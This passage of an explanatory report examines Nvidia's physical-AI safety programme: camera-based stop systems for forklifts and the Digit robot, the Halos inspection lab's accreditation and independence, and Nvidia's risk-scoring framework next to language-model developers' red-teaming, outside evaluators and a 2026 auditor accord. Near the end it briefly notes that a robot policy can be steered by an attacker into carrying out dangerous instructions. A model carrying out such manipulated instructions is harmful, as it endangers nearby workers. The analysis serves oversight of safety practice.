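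Nvidia promotes the outside-in approach as a way to reduce both safety incidents and false stops. Fewer false stops are plausible, because cameras outside the trailer do not mistake its walls for obstacles. Fewer incidents are harder to establish, because a forklift with its safety function on is slow but protected, and muting that function can add risk inside the trailer. The cameras could offset this risk by detecting people elsewhere who are outside the forklift's view. Whether they do depends on how often the system misses people or gives delayed warnings at the site.

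### How Agility uses Halos in Digit

Agility is building a detection system for its Digit robot with IGX Thor and Halos Core. As Nvidia describes it, the system relies on sensors on the robot, so Digit can use it in areas without warehouse cameras. But the robot sometimes blocks part of its own view, such as when it carries a large box, and outside cameras could help in those cases.

The Outside-In Safety Blueprint does include an example with a simulated Digit, which is separate from Agility's system. Warehouse cameras estimate the distance between the robot and a person, and the software chooses one of three commands:

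| Distance | Command |
|---|---|
| More than 2 metres | Normal operation |
| 1 to 2 metres | Slow down |
| Less than 1 metre | Emergency stop |

These distances look too short for someone walking quickly towards the robot. If detection takes 600 to 800 milliseconds, as in the forklift tests, and the sample receiver adds up to 100 milliseconds, a person moving at 1.6 metres per second can walk up to 1.4 metres before the robot receives a command. The command to slow down could arrive when the person is 0.6 metres away, and the emergency stop could come after they have reached the robot. This example uses another version of the perception software, so the delay may be different, but the robot also needs time to stop once it has the command.

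The sample receiver keeps following the last command when no new one arrives, which is safe if that command was to stop. But if it was "normal operation", the robot continues at full speed while the software ignores reports from a camera it now treats as unreliable. Nvidia offers the example as a preview, and a developer could fix both problems with larger distances and a rule that slows the robot whenever information is missing.

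IGX Thor and Halos Core can run the software that detects a person and triggers an emergency stop, but Agility has to make sure that a two-legged robot can stop without falling or dropping its load on someone.

Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, said at the launch that safety had to be "validated across the entire system". The announcement gives no detection rates, stopping distances or injury figures for Digit with the new system. It lists five companies that were developing applications with the Outside-In Safety Blueprint: FORT Robotics, Inventec, KION Group, Lyte AI and Neurealm. Their work shows interest in the approach, but it doesn't establish that they trust it to protect workers.

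## What the Halos inspection lab checks, and how independent it is

Nvidia's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab checks whether a company has built Nvidia's safety components into its product correctly. Agility plans to take its Digit robot through the lab before an outside agency decides whether to certify it. ANAB has accredited the lab under ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. But ANAB lists it in a class for inspectors who belong to a company with a stake in the product, and most of the lab's criteria come from Nvidia's manuals.

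### Accreditation, inspection, assessment and certification

To accredit the lab, ANAB examines whether it has competent staff, sound procedures and safeguards against bias, but does not examine any robot. Nvidia cites an "international treaty" under which other countries recognise certificates from accredited bodies. This is an arrangement among accreditation bodies rather than a treaty, and its members evaluate one another, as ILAC's *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020) explains. Recognition abroad means that others accept the lab's work as competent, but it does not give a robot permission to operate there.

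Inspection compares a particular product or design with stated requirements. It usually involves professional judgement as well as measurement, and the 2026 edition of ISO 17020 now includes both in its definition of inspection, according to CITA's *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026).

"Assessment" is a looser word for judging evidence. ANAB assesses the lab, and TÜV Rheinland assessed Nvidia's DRIVE AV driving software. An assessment may produce a report but no certificate.

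Certification is a formal statement by an independent third party that a product, process or system meets a standard. Nvidia confuses the term by calling products that pass its inspection "Halos Certified". Nvidia's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* says that the label means Nvidia's experts have reviewed a product's design and documents, and that final certification by an outside agency "remains a separate assessment".

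### How a robot maker goes through the process

Suppose an invented company, Tern Robotics, builds a wheeled robot that carries crates around a warehouse. An IGX Thor computer runs the software that detects people and signals the robot to stop.

Tern asks the lab to inspect the robot. At a first meeting, Nvidia's inspectors hand over the checklists they will use. Tern then supplies its designs and supporting evidence, and the inspectors hold a series of audits, writing a list of open points after each one. They might find that Tern has not connected one of Thor's hardware error signals to the emergency stop, so the robot would keep driving after a fault. Tern corrects the design, and after the last audit the lab issues a report and a certificate.

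Tern takes these to one of the six agencies that Nvidia lists: TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD, UL Solutions, SGS, exida or CertX. The agency has to consider the whole robot, including parts Nvidia did not supply, such as the brakes. It can ask for more evidence or refuse to certify the robot.

| Document | Issued by | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation certificate | ANAB | The lab is competent to do the inspections in its scope | Whether any robot is safe |
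| Inspection report | Nvidia's lab | What the inspectors examined and found | Whatever they did not examine |
| Inspection certificate | Nvidia's lab | Tern's documents meet the listed requirements | Whether the finished robot behaves as documented |
| Final certificate | Outside agency | The robot, or a named part of it, meets a standard | Whether it is safe in conditions the certificate does not cover |

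### What the accreditation covers

ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) comes with a list of everything the lab may inspect as an accredited body. The 6 June 2025 version has 11 entries, and the method for each is a "review of documentation". The documents can include Tern's test results, but no entry includes running the robot or measuring its stopping distance.

The lab's accredited methods do not include closed-track tests of prototype cars, though Nvidia may well run such tests. Some press coverage gives a different impression. Liu's *From the Lab to the Road* opens with engineers watching a prototype car on a closed track and describes this as a test at the lab.

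In nine of the 11 entries, the inspectors check a product against Nvidia's own requirements, which Nvidia bases on public standards. For robots, these requirements are in an application note on using IGX in safety-related systems. Nvidia offers a note on this subject only under a non-disclosure agreement. If the two notes are the same, a warehouse worker or a safety researcher cannot read the criteria behind Tern's certificate.

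The other two entries cover UN vehicle regulations and the use of AI in safety functions. For AI, the lab applies ISO/PAS 8800, which is for road vehicles, and uses TR 5469 for information. The lab therefore inspects a robot maker's AI against a car specification or a report that contains no requirements. This is mostly due to the state of the standards, since TS 22440 is still a draft.

The lab's accreditation has a clearer gap in cybersecurity. Agility and Nvidia intend to use the lab to check Digit's protections against hacking, but the cybersecurity entries in the June 2025 scope cover only DRIVE, Nvidia's vehicle platform. The lab can still examine a robot's cybersecurity, but that work is not accredited unless ANAB has since widened the scope.

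### Why the lab is a type C body

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, under which ANAB accredited the lab, sorts inspection bodies into three types. PJLA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2012-Inspection Body Working Document* (2016), a checklist from another accreditation body, gives the definitions:

- A type A body is a third party, independent of everyone involved with the product.
- A type B body is a separate part of a company that designs, makes, supplies or uses the kind of item it inspects, and it works only for that company.
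- A type C body also belongs to such a company, but it need not be a separate part of it and may inspect for outside customers.

ANAB lists Nvidia as a "Type C (second party) body". In inspection, the first party provides the product, and the second party has an interest in it as a user. A typical second party is a carmaker checking the brakes it buys. Nvidia is unusual because it sells parts to the company whose product it inspects.

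ILAC describes the types as showing how inspectors are related to the items they inspect, so type C does not imply poor work. A body owned by a company that supplies those items cannot become type A by adding safeguards. For the lab to qualify, Nvidia would have to give it up, or at least give up any power to influence its results.

All three types must be impartial, meaning that commercial pressure must not affect their findings. In Nvidia's June 2026 announcement of the lab's accreditation for robots, Laurie Locascio, the head of ANAB's parent organisation ANSI, said the accreditation confirmed the lab's "competence and impartiality". That statement is consistent with type C, as is the claim on another version of Nvidia's page that the lab "conducts impartial assessments". But Nvidia's main page also advertises "independent inspection", which is wrong if "independent" is meant in the standard's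 sense. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) uses the word more carefully in its text, applying it to ANAB's verification of the lab.

According to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a new edition of the standard appeared on 27 March 2026, and accredited bodies have three years to adopt it. It replaces the three types with two, type A and "type non-A". European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* describes this as a welcome reduction in ambiguity. However, a reader can no longer tell from the type alone whether a company's inspectors serve outside customers. Nvidia's current certificate expires on 2 January 2027. Under the new edition, the lab would almost certainly be non-A.

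### From four members to 43

The lab began with vehicles. ANAB's first scope, from January 2025, has seven entries, all for cars or AI in general. When Nvidia launched Halos that March, it named four inaugural members: the car-parts makers Ficosa and Continental, and the sensor and chip makers OMNIVISION and onsemi.

In June 2025, ANAB (2025) added standards for industrial machines, robots and farm machinery. Companies that joined the lab around then included Boston Dynamics, Bosch and NexCOBOT, which makes robot controllers. A year later, more of the lab's 43 members worked on robots (23) than on vehicles (16), and 4 worked on both.

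A company can join the lab without having passed an inspection. Novanta, which makes motion-control parts for robots, announced that it had joined and that it "will work with NVIDIA" on compatibility with its safety requirements, which means the work was still to be done. The Robot Report called NexCOBOT's parent company "a certified member" in the same sentence in which it said the company would now integrate its products with Nvidia's platform. A buyer could easily take "certified" to mean that Nvidia had already inspected the products.

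### Whether any results are public

No completed inspection report or refusal to certify appears to be public. Nvidia's written descriptions of the lab explain what "Halos Certified" means but don't name a product that has earned the label. Members have announced that they joined, but their announcements don't include inspection findings. As of June 2026, Agility's inspection had not yet taken place.

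The lab may still have finished inspections. ISO/IEC 17020 makes a client's information confidential unless the client publishes it or agrees to its release. The 2026 edition keeps this rule, according to NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026). If the lab refused Tern a certificate, it could not simply announce the refusal.

Even with confidentiality, Nvidia could publish how many inspections the lab has completed, how many products failed and what kinds of mistake were most common, without identifying anyone. It could also make a short public summary a condition of the Halos Certified label. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the lab ever rejects a product.

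### Nvidia's interest in the outcome

Nvidia earns money when Tern builds robots around IGX Thor. A refusal could delay Nvidia's sales or lead Tern to buy computers from another company, so Nvidia has a financial reason to be lenient.

The choice of criteria may be a bigger problem than leniency. Checking whether Tern followed Nvidia's manual will not easily reveal a mistake in the manual. For example, a forklift maker could integrate Nvidia's trailer-loading software correctly and still have a system that discards a detection of a person when it comes from a camera of doubtful reliability. To catch that flaw, the inspectors would have to look beyond the integration and criticise their own employer's design.

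The concern is greater because Riccardo Mariani, who led the work on TR 5469, is also the contact named on ANAB's record of the lab. Such overlap is common in a small field where experts with his experience are scarce, but it leaves fewer people who could notice a shared blind spot.

The standard provides some protection. Inspectors' pay must not depend on the results, and the lab must look for threats to its impartiality and deal with them. Under the 2026 rules for non-A bodies, a person who supplied or designed an item may not inspect it unless the inspection scheme explicitly allows this. An Nvidia engineer who helped Tern design its emergency stop should therefore not inspect it. These rules separate roles within Nvidia, but the people in those roles all work for the company.

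There is still a good case for having the supplier inspect. Nvidia reports more than 22,000 safety mechanisms in Thor, and an outsider new to the chip could easily overlook the error signal that Tern forgot to connect. Nvidia's engineers know which signals matter and which mistakes customers tend to make. Nvidia also has a reason to be strict, because an injury caused by a Halos Certified robot could harm it far more than losing one customer. The lab's decision is also not final.

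### How far the outside agency relies on the lab

Nvidia says all six agencies "recognize" the lab as part of their certification process, but none of the announcements explains what this involves. An agency might read the lab's report and repeat the work, recheck a sample, or accept the findings without rechecking. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products, allows a certifier to use earlier results only if it takes responsibility for them and satisfies itself that whoever produced them was competent. The agency is therefore responsible for its decision but largely free to choose how much to recheck.

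An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose Tern's design contains a serious integration mistake. The lab misses such mistakes with probability m, and the agency misses one in ten of those in the material it examines. If the agency re-examines a share r of the lab's work, the probability that the mistake survives both is

m × [(1 − r) + 0.1r]

| Arrangement | If the lab misses 10% | If the lab misses 30% |
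|---|---|---|
| No lab, and the agency examines everything | 10% | 10% |
| The lab, then the agency examines everything again | 1% | 3% |
| The lab, then the agency re-examines a fifth | 8% | 25% |

A second examination helps a great deal if the agency actually carries it out. If the agency mostly relies on a lab less thorough than itself, the result is worse than having no lab. Even the 1% is optimistic, because the lab and the agency may read the same documents and overlook the same problem.

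The advertised time saving depends partly on not repeating work. Nvidia tells partners that they "don't need to reevaluate the platform from scratch". Some of this is ordinary practice, since it makes little sense for every robot maker to pay for an examination of IGX Thor if TÜV Rheinland, an outside body, has already done it. Relying on the lab's view of how Tern connected Thor to its brakes is different, because only Nvidia has made that judgement.

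In June 2026, even the first kind of reuse was incomplete for robots. Nvidia described IGX Thor and Halos Core as "preassessed", but TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting whether they were ready for certification. TÜV SÜD had inspected the Thor chip and Halos Core only against the car standard, ISO 26262.

The agencies also have business ties to the programme. CertX, a brand of the Swiss testing company SGS, has joined the lab's group of members and recognises its reports, according to Automotive World's *SGS strengthens Digital Trust capabilities through CertX collaboration with Nvidia*. SGS presents this as part of a plan to earn at least 200 million Swiss francs more from digital assurance in 2027 than in 2023. That target covers much more than Nvidia, and certifiers always depend on fees from the companies they certify. Still, an agency that wants a steady flow of customers from the lab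 has some reason not to reject its findings often. The agencies could ease this worry by publishing what "recognize" means, in particular which of the lab's findings they always recheck.

### Whether the lab ties robot makers to Nvidia

Trade reporters have read Halos as a commercial strategy. Liang's headline calls it a bid to make certification "the robotics gateway". *机器人进工厂，先过英伟达这一关*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, calls it the first toll booth of the robot age. The article compares Halos with CUDA, the software Nvidia introduced in 2006 for programming its graphics chips. Developers built so much on CUDA that moving to a rival's chip now costs more than the chip itself. The article argues that Halos adds a "compliance lock", because a company that changes its hardware also risks losing its safety approvals.

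TMTPost reports that conventional certification takes four to five years and 15% to 25% of a project's budget, and expects Halos to cut the time to about two years. It also says start-ups have about three years between raising money and mass production. If these figures are right, a start-up that takes the conventional route would not be certified in time for mass production, so in practice it would need the lab. But TMTPost does not explain where its estimates come from, and the two-year figure is a forecast. No robot maker has publicly reported finishing the Halos process.

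A manufacturer can go straight to TÜV SÜD or UL Solutions with a robot that contains no Nvidia parts, since standards such as IEC 61508 do not require any particular supplier. According to USA Automation, robot makers have traditionally used separate safety controllers. NexCOBOT's parent company had already developed its own safety hardware and software before it joined the lab. A rival chipmaker could also seek accreditation for its own inspection body. Liu writes that Halos does not bind partners to a commercial stack, and the published descriptions mention no contractual requirement that contradicts this.

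How hard it is for a company to leave Nvidia depends on which components perform its safety function. Suppose Tern uses a laser scanner and a separate safety controller to stop the robot, and uses Thor only to plan routes. Tern could then replace Thor with another computer and keep most of its safety evidence, as long as it showed that the new computer could not interfere with the controller.

If Thor itself detects people and orders the stop, replacing it is much harder. Tern could reuse its list of hazards and its brake measurements, but it would have to redo the analysis of hardware faults, the separation between programs and the tests of how quickly the robot reacts. The Halos certificate would be no use for the new design. The lab is only part of the cause, since much of this would be true of any supplier's computer, but Nvidia makes its computer faster to adopt without making it any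 faster to replace.

Agility is closer to the second case, because it is building IGX Thor into the system that detects people near Digit. A simple scanner may not be enough for a robot that walks, reaches and carries loads among workers, so the companies that most need AI in their safety functions are also the most exposed to lock-in.

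## How this compares with the practice of language-model developers

Companies that build large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test mainly for how people might misuse a model's answers and what a model might do with access to computers. Each describes its approach in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. They usually publish a system card with each major model, which reports the tests and their results.

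| | Cosmos guardrail | Halos | Language-model developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm considered | Harmful content and recognisable faces | Injury by a vehicle or robot | Help with weapons or cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control over a model |
| How acceptable risk is set | No published limit | Integrity levels and target failure rates | Capability thresholds, mostly in words |
| Evidence published | Number of red-team tests, few results | Certificates and targets, few failure rates | Test results for major models |
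| Who checks | Nvidia's own red team | Nvidia's lab and outside agencies | The developer's staff and, at some companies, outside evaluators |
| After release | Nvidia can monitor only the copies it hosts | Nvidia plans to monitor cars in use | The developer can monitor accounts and withdraw a hosted model |

### Where Cosmos falls in Nvidia's framework

Nvidia's own framework, set out in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), lists four hazards that the most capable models may present: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. A car braking too late on a wet road falls instead under the general part of the framework, which also covers Nvidia's other AI products.

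In the general part, engineers rate a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and the highest of the three counts. Use in robotics or transport rates 3. A model with a wide variety of distinct capabilities rates 4. This seems to fit Cosmos 3, which generates video and sound, answers questions and proposes actions. A robot policy could rate 4 for autonomy if a person oversees it and 5 if it acts without the user's approval. The framework gives no rating for Cosmos itself.

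The rating determines who has to approve the model. At level 3, engineers document their safety measures and test results and review them periodically. Level 4 needs approval from the head of the business unit, and level 5 from an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee. But Nvidia has to rate Cosmos before it knows how customers will use it. A developer might use the same downloaded model to make videos for training a self-driving car or to control a robot arm with nobody watching.

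Ordinary safeguards do not lower the rating. According to Simkin and colleagues, a vehicle's perception software stays at level 3 even if it is perfectly accurate and has a backup. Functional-safety engineers also judge how serious a hazard is before they count the protection against it.

### How Nvidia scores a hazard

After the first rating, engineers score each hazard from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

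Frequency runs from 1 (very low probability) to 4 (high probability). Each of the other four factors is 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher numbers for hazards that last longer, arrive faster, are harder to detect or occur more randomly.

The formula looks like the ratings for severity, exposure and controllability in ISO 26262, but it has no term for how badly people are hurt, or how many. Suppose a car trained on faulty clips very rarely brakes too late, and the fault is hidden and random. The late braking lasts a second or two, so its duration is "transient", and the score is

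1 × (0.5 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 10

The score is the same whether the car bruises the pedestrian or kills them. If engineers count the duration of the injury instead, a death is permanent and the score rises to 16. Now suppose that a video model often generates an offensive gesture, which appears suddenly, is brief and easy to notice, and turns up evenly across all kinds of scene. That scores

4 × (0.5 + 2) × (0.5 + 1) = 15

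The gesture is a bigger risk than the collision on one reading, and the two are almost equal on the other. Simkin and colleagues write that the exact score of a single risk means little and that comparisons between risks are far more useful. But here the comparison is unreliable because it depends on the reading.

The frequency scale contributes to this because a "high" probability counts four times as much as a "very low" one, whereas each step between SILs is a factor of ten. Nvidia doesn't define these terms numerically, so two teams could rate the same hazard differently. The framework also doesn't give a score at which the company would refuse to release a model.

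### The Cosmos guardrail as an example of a control

Nvidia judges a safety measure by which factor in the formula it lowers. Simkin and colleagues use the Cosmos guardrail as an example of a measure that makes a hazard less frequent. They use pre-Guard as an example of an "input rail", which can reject or change what the user typed, and post-Guard as an example of an "output rail", which can reject or change what the model generated.

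This is a fair description of what the filters are for, but the framework contains no score for Cosmos with and without them. Its only worked example is a model that could spread disinformation. Blocking toxic prompts lowers the likelihood, limiting requests slows the onset, and a hidden watermark makes the output easier to detect. Together these measures reduce the score from 49 to 5. The formula cannot produce 49 (the nearest possible score is 48), so the example is best read as a template for documenting an assessment.

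It is still useful for working out what changes when people can download a model. The ratings below are one set that takes the score from 48 to 5:

| Situation | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 4 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2) | 48 |
| Hosted model with all three controls | 1 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 2) | 5 |
| Downloaded model, filter and watermark on | 1 × (1 + 2) × (0.5 + 2) | 7.5 |
| Downloaded model, filter only | 1 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2) | 12 |
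| Downloaded model, everything off | 4 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2) | 48 |

Nvidia cannot limit requests to a model running on someone else's computer, and the user decides whether to use the other two controls. A single score after controls is therefore misleading for a downloaded model, and Nvidia would do better to publish a range of scores.

Several of the framework's other measures have the same limit. Nvidia can roll a hosted model back to an earlier version or withdraw it, but copies people have already downloaded keep working. The framework also mentions licences that forbid certain uses, but the later licence for Cosmos 3 has no such restrictions.

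### What a study of twelve frameworks found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 criteria to compare the frameworks of twelve developers with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%.

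The weakness most relevant to physical AI is in defining risk tolerance, the greatest risk a company is prepared to accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25% on this. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition attached. Functional safety is strongest on this point, because a rating such as "SIL 2" gives a robot maker a numerical limit on the failure rate.

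Most developers also scored close to zero on looking for previously unidentified risks, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks, so a developer may do more or less than its framework promises. They also checked whether a commitment was present but did not judge its quality. They think the low scores may be natural in such a young field.

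### Closed video generators

The closest equivalents of the Cosmos guardrail are the filters around commercial video generators. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes filters that, like those in Cosmos, check both prompts and generated frames. Sora 2's filters also check transcripts of generated speech, for which Cosmos has no documented check.

OpenAI and Nvidia handle real people's likenesses very differently. When Sora 2 launched in September 2025, people could record themselves and decide who could use their likeness, and OpenAI restricted uploads of pictures showing realistic people. The Cosmos filter pixelates any large enough face it detects, whether or not the person is real or agreed to appear. A hosted service can link a face to an account and a record of consent, but a program on a private computer has no such record. Blurring every face is therefore a sensible default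 there, though the user can turn it off.

OpenAI also put a visible watermark and a digital record of origin on Sora videos. Google puts an invisible watermark, SynthID, in videos from its Veo generator and lets developers using the Veo API exclude people from videos. Nvidia encourages visible watermarks but does not build them into its foundation models, as Simkin and colleagues confirm.

The biggest difference is in what the developers publish about error rates. OpenAI tested Sora 2 with thousands of adversarial prompts and published two figures for each kind of content. For violence and gore, the safeguards prevented unsafe output 95.1% of the time and allowed acceptable requests 97.0% of the time. Nvidia has published neither figure for the Cosmos guardrail as a whole.

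If the second figure held for accident scenes, a carmaker who asked for 1,000 acceptable scenes would lose about 30. It may well not hold, because safety engineers write different prompts from people using an entertainment app. OpenAI can also refuse to generate realistic collisions without losing much, but some of Nvidia's customers need them. A developer could at least compare its own results with the figure.

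The first figure shows why hosting matters. An unsafe request gets through 4.9% of the time, so if attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds would be

1 − 0.951^n

This passes one half at 14 attempts, by which time a company that hosts its model could have closed the account.

### Testing whether a robot model recognises danger

None of these filters tests a model's judgement about physical harm. Google DeepMind does test this judgement in Gemini Robotics, a family of models that interpret camera images and control robots. Gemini Robotics is the closest comparison to a Cosmos 3 policy.

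Sermanet and colleagues (2025) introduced the test, called ASIMOV, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They used AI models to turn pictures of real places and hospital injury reports into situations that a robot should avoid. The model being tested has to judge whether an action is acceptable. For example, a robot that puts a plastic bowl on a hot stove may start a fire, even though it touches nobody and breaks no speed limit. A sensor that stops the arm when a person comes near would not prevent this.

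The researchers also gave models a "constitution", a list of rules for robots. With the best constitution, which they generated from the data, a model's judgements agreed with people's 84.3% of the time. A second version of the benchmark, released with Gemini Robotics 1.5 in September 2025, added video and new types of question.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind reported results for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model that reasons about scenes and plans a robot's tasks. It recognised injury risks better than the general model Gemini 3 Flash, by 6% in text and 10% in video. It was also better than earlier versions at obeying physical limits, such as an instruction not to pick up anything heavier than 20 kg.

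These are real improvements, but a score on a benchmark is not an accident rate. Suppose a robot faces one such choice in every 1,000 hours of work and misjudges 15.7% of them. That gives

0.157 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ misjudgements per hour

which is about 160 times the SIL 2 limit. Some of the misjudgements would be excessive caution, many of the rest would injure nobody, and the test cases may be harder than everyday ones. Even so, 84.3% is far from good enough for the model to be the only protection. Google DeepMind does not propose that. It intends its models to work with separate low-level controllers that handle matters such as collisions and the force of contact.

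Nvidia's documentation for Cosmos 3 reports no test of this kind. Such a test would make sense because the reasoning part of Cosmos 3 answers questions about pictures and videos, as ASIMOV requires.

Downloadable weights are an advantage for outside testing. Anyone with suitable hardware could run the ASIMOV questions on Cosmos 3 and publish the score without asking Nvidia. Researchers studying a closed model depend on the access its developer allows, and the developer can change the model between tests.

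### Safety cases and outside evaluators

In November 2026, OpenAI described its use of safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now reviews a model before staff can use it and again before release. Makers of driverless cars already know safety cases from UL 4600, but the arguments in theirs differ from those in OpenAI's.

According to Stelling and colleagues, a safety case for a language model usually rests on one of three arguments: the model lacks the dangerous capability, safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had that capability, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. For a Cosmos policy moving a robot arm, the capability argument works if the motors are too weak to injure anyone, and the safeguards argument works if a separate function stops the arm. The argument that the model is unlikely to attempt harm is much weaker here, because a policy with no harmful aim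 can still misjudge the distance to someone's hand.

Physical machines also need to stop faster than language models do. OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That may be quick enough for an experiment in a data centre, but a car at 50 km/h travels almost 500 metres in that time, and a forklift at 1.5 metres per second travels about 52. Physical machines therefore need an onboard stop function that works without an external order.

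Language-model developers have recently gone further than Nvidia in letting outsiders examine their work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had much the same access as Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These four organizations publish their own findings, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

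In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of catastrophe from models pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to be dangerous. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Both the claim and METR's objection to it are public.

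The public has nothing comparable for Halos. When TÜV Rheinland or TÜV SÜD examines Nvidia's work, Nvidia mostly reports the standard and the result, without the examiner's reasoning or any objections. An evaluator working under terms like METR's could ask how often the two driving stacks fail together, or how many harmless accident scenes the Cosmos filters refuse, and publish the answer.

METR and the other evaluators depend on the developer for access, and no law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to renew these arrangements. Certification of a safety function is slower and narrower, but it ends with the product passing or failing a published standard.

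### What each tradition lacks

Functional safety starts from a defined use, such as a particular forklift in a particular kind of building. Cosmos has no single use, because the same weights can be used in a forklift, a surgical training tool or film production. SOTIF includes a search for unknown hazards, but like functional safety, it needs a product and a description of where people will use it.

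In its listing for the first Cosmos guardrail, Nvidia entered "None Known" under life-critical impact. That is a reasonable answer for a filter that moderates prompts, but the answer could be different for a developer who trains a fall detector on the videos that pass the filter, because the filter may have removed the worst falls.

Frontier safety frameworks start from what a model can do, so developers can test it before anyone has chosen a use. They also account for people who try to make the model misbehave. Functional-safety analysis mostly deals with accidental faults. Separate cybersecurity standards cover attackers, but they concentrate on break-ins. A robot that follows spoken instructions can be dangerous without a break-in, for example if someone tells it to push a crate against a wall, knowing that a colleague is standing between them.

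What frontier frameworks rarely contain is a failure rate. There is a partial excuse for this. Suppose that a robot receives a dangerous instruction once in ten hours, that its policy carries out one in 1,000 of them, and that a separate stop function fails once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, the rate is

10⁻¹ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

which is right at the SIL 3 limit. But an attacker does not choose instructions at random. Once they find wording that works, they can repeat it, and the policy may then carry out every dangerous instruction. The rate rises to 10⁻⁴ per hour, a thousand times higher. An average over test prompts says little about this situation.

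A failure rate is more meaningful for the stop function than for the policy. If the stop function measures the distance to a person and ignores the instruction given to the robot, the wording of that instruction cannot change how often it fails. Developers can therefore use red-teaming to find out how the policy goes wrong and functional safety to limit the damage when it does.

Nvidia's framework already borrows an idea that could connect the two, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a product is meant to work, such as dry roads in daylight. Simkin and colleagues let a model drop from level 5 to level 4 if engineers test it within such a domain and technically prevent its use elsewhere. Nvidia cannot enforce this for downloaded Cosmos weights, but a robot maker can, for example by locking a policy so that it runs only on one model of arm, below a set speed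 and inside one type of work cell. The robot maker could then measure how often the policy fails under those conditions.

### Whether the US auditor commitment covers physical AI

On 29 September 2026, Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

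In December, the companies agreed on dates, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. Each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by then. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

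The commitment probably does not cover Cosmos or Halos. The accord is about frontier models, and the risks that Mascellino lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems, with no mention of robots or vehicles. The name does not exclude Cosmos or Halos, though, since "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

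The White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to models that access "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A robot arm is a technical system, so this might cover a model that took control of an arm without permission. It would not obviously cover a Cosmos policy that has permission to move the arm and hits someone with it.

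What Nvidia's auditor would examine depends on the definition of a frontier model. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes the "covered frontier models" in a separate federal framework as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. Nvidia's 2025 definition is stricter, because a model must exceed the most advanced models in existence. Simkin and colleagues wrote at the time that Nvidia was not developing any such models. If the company still used that definition and had still built no such model, its auditor could have nothing to examine, a result the signatories are unlikely to have intended.

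Nvidia could give its auditor a wider task. The accord calls for controls on a model's "capabilities and alignment", and an auditor could reasonably treat the ability to move a robot as a capability. Even then, the auditor would check whether Nvidia's internal controls work, not measure how often a forklift's cameras miss a person. Nvidia could clarify the audit's scope by publishing a list of the models its auditor will examine.
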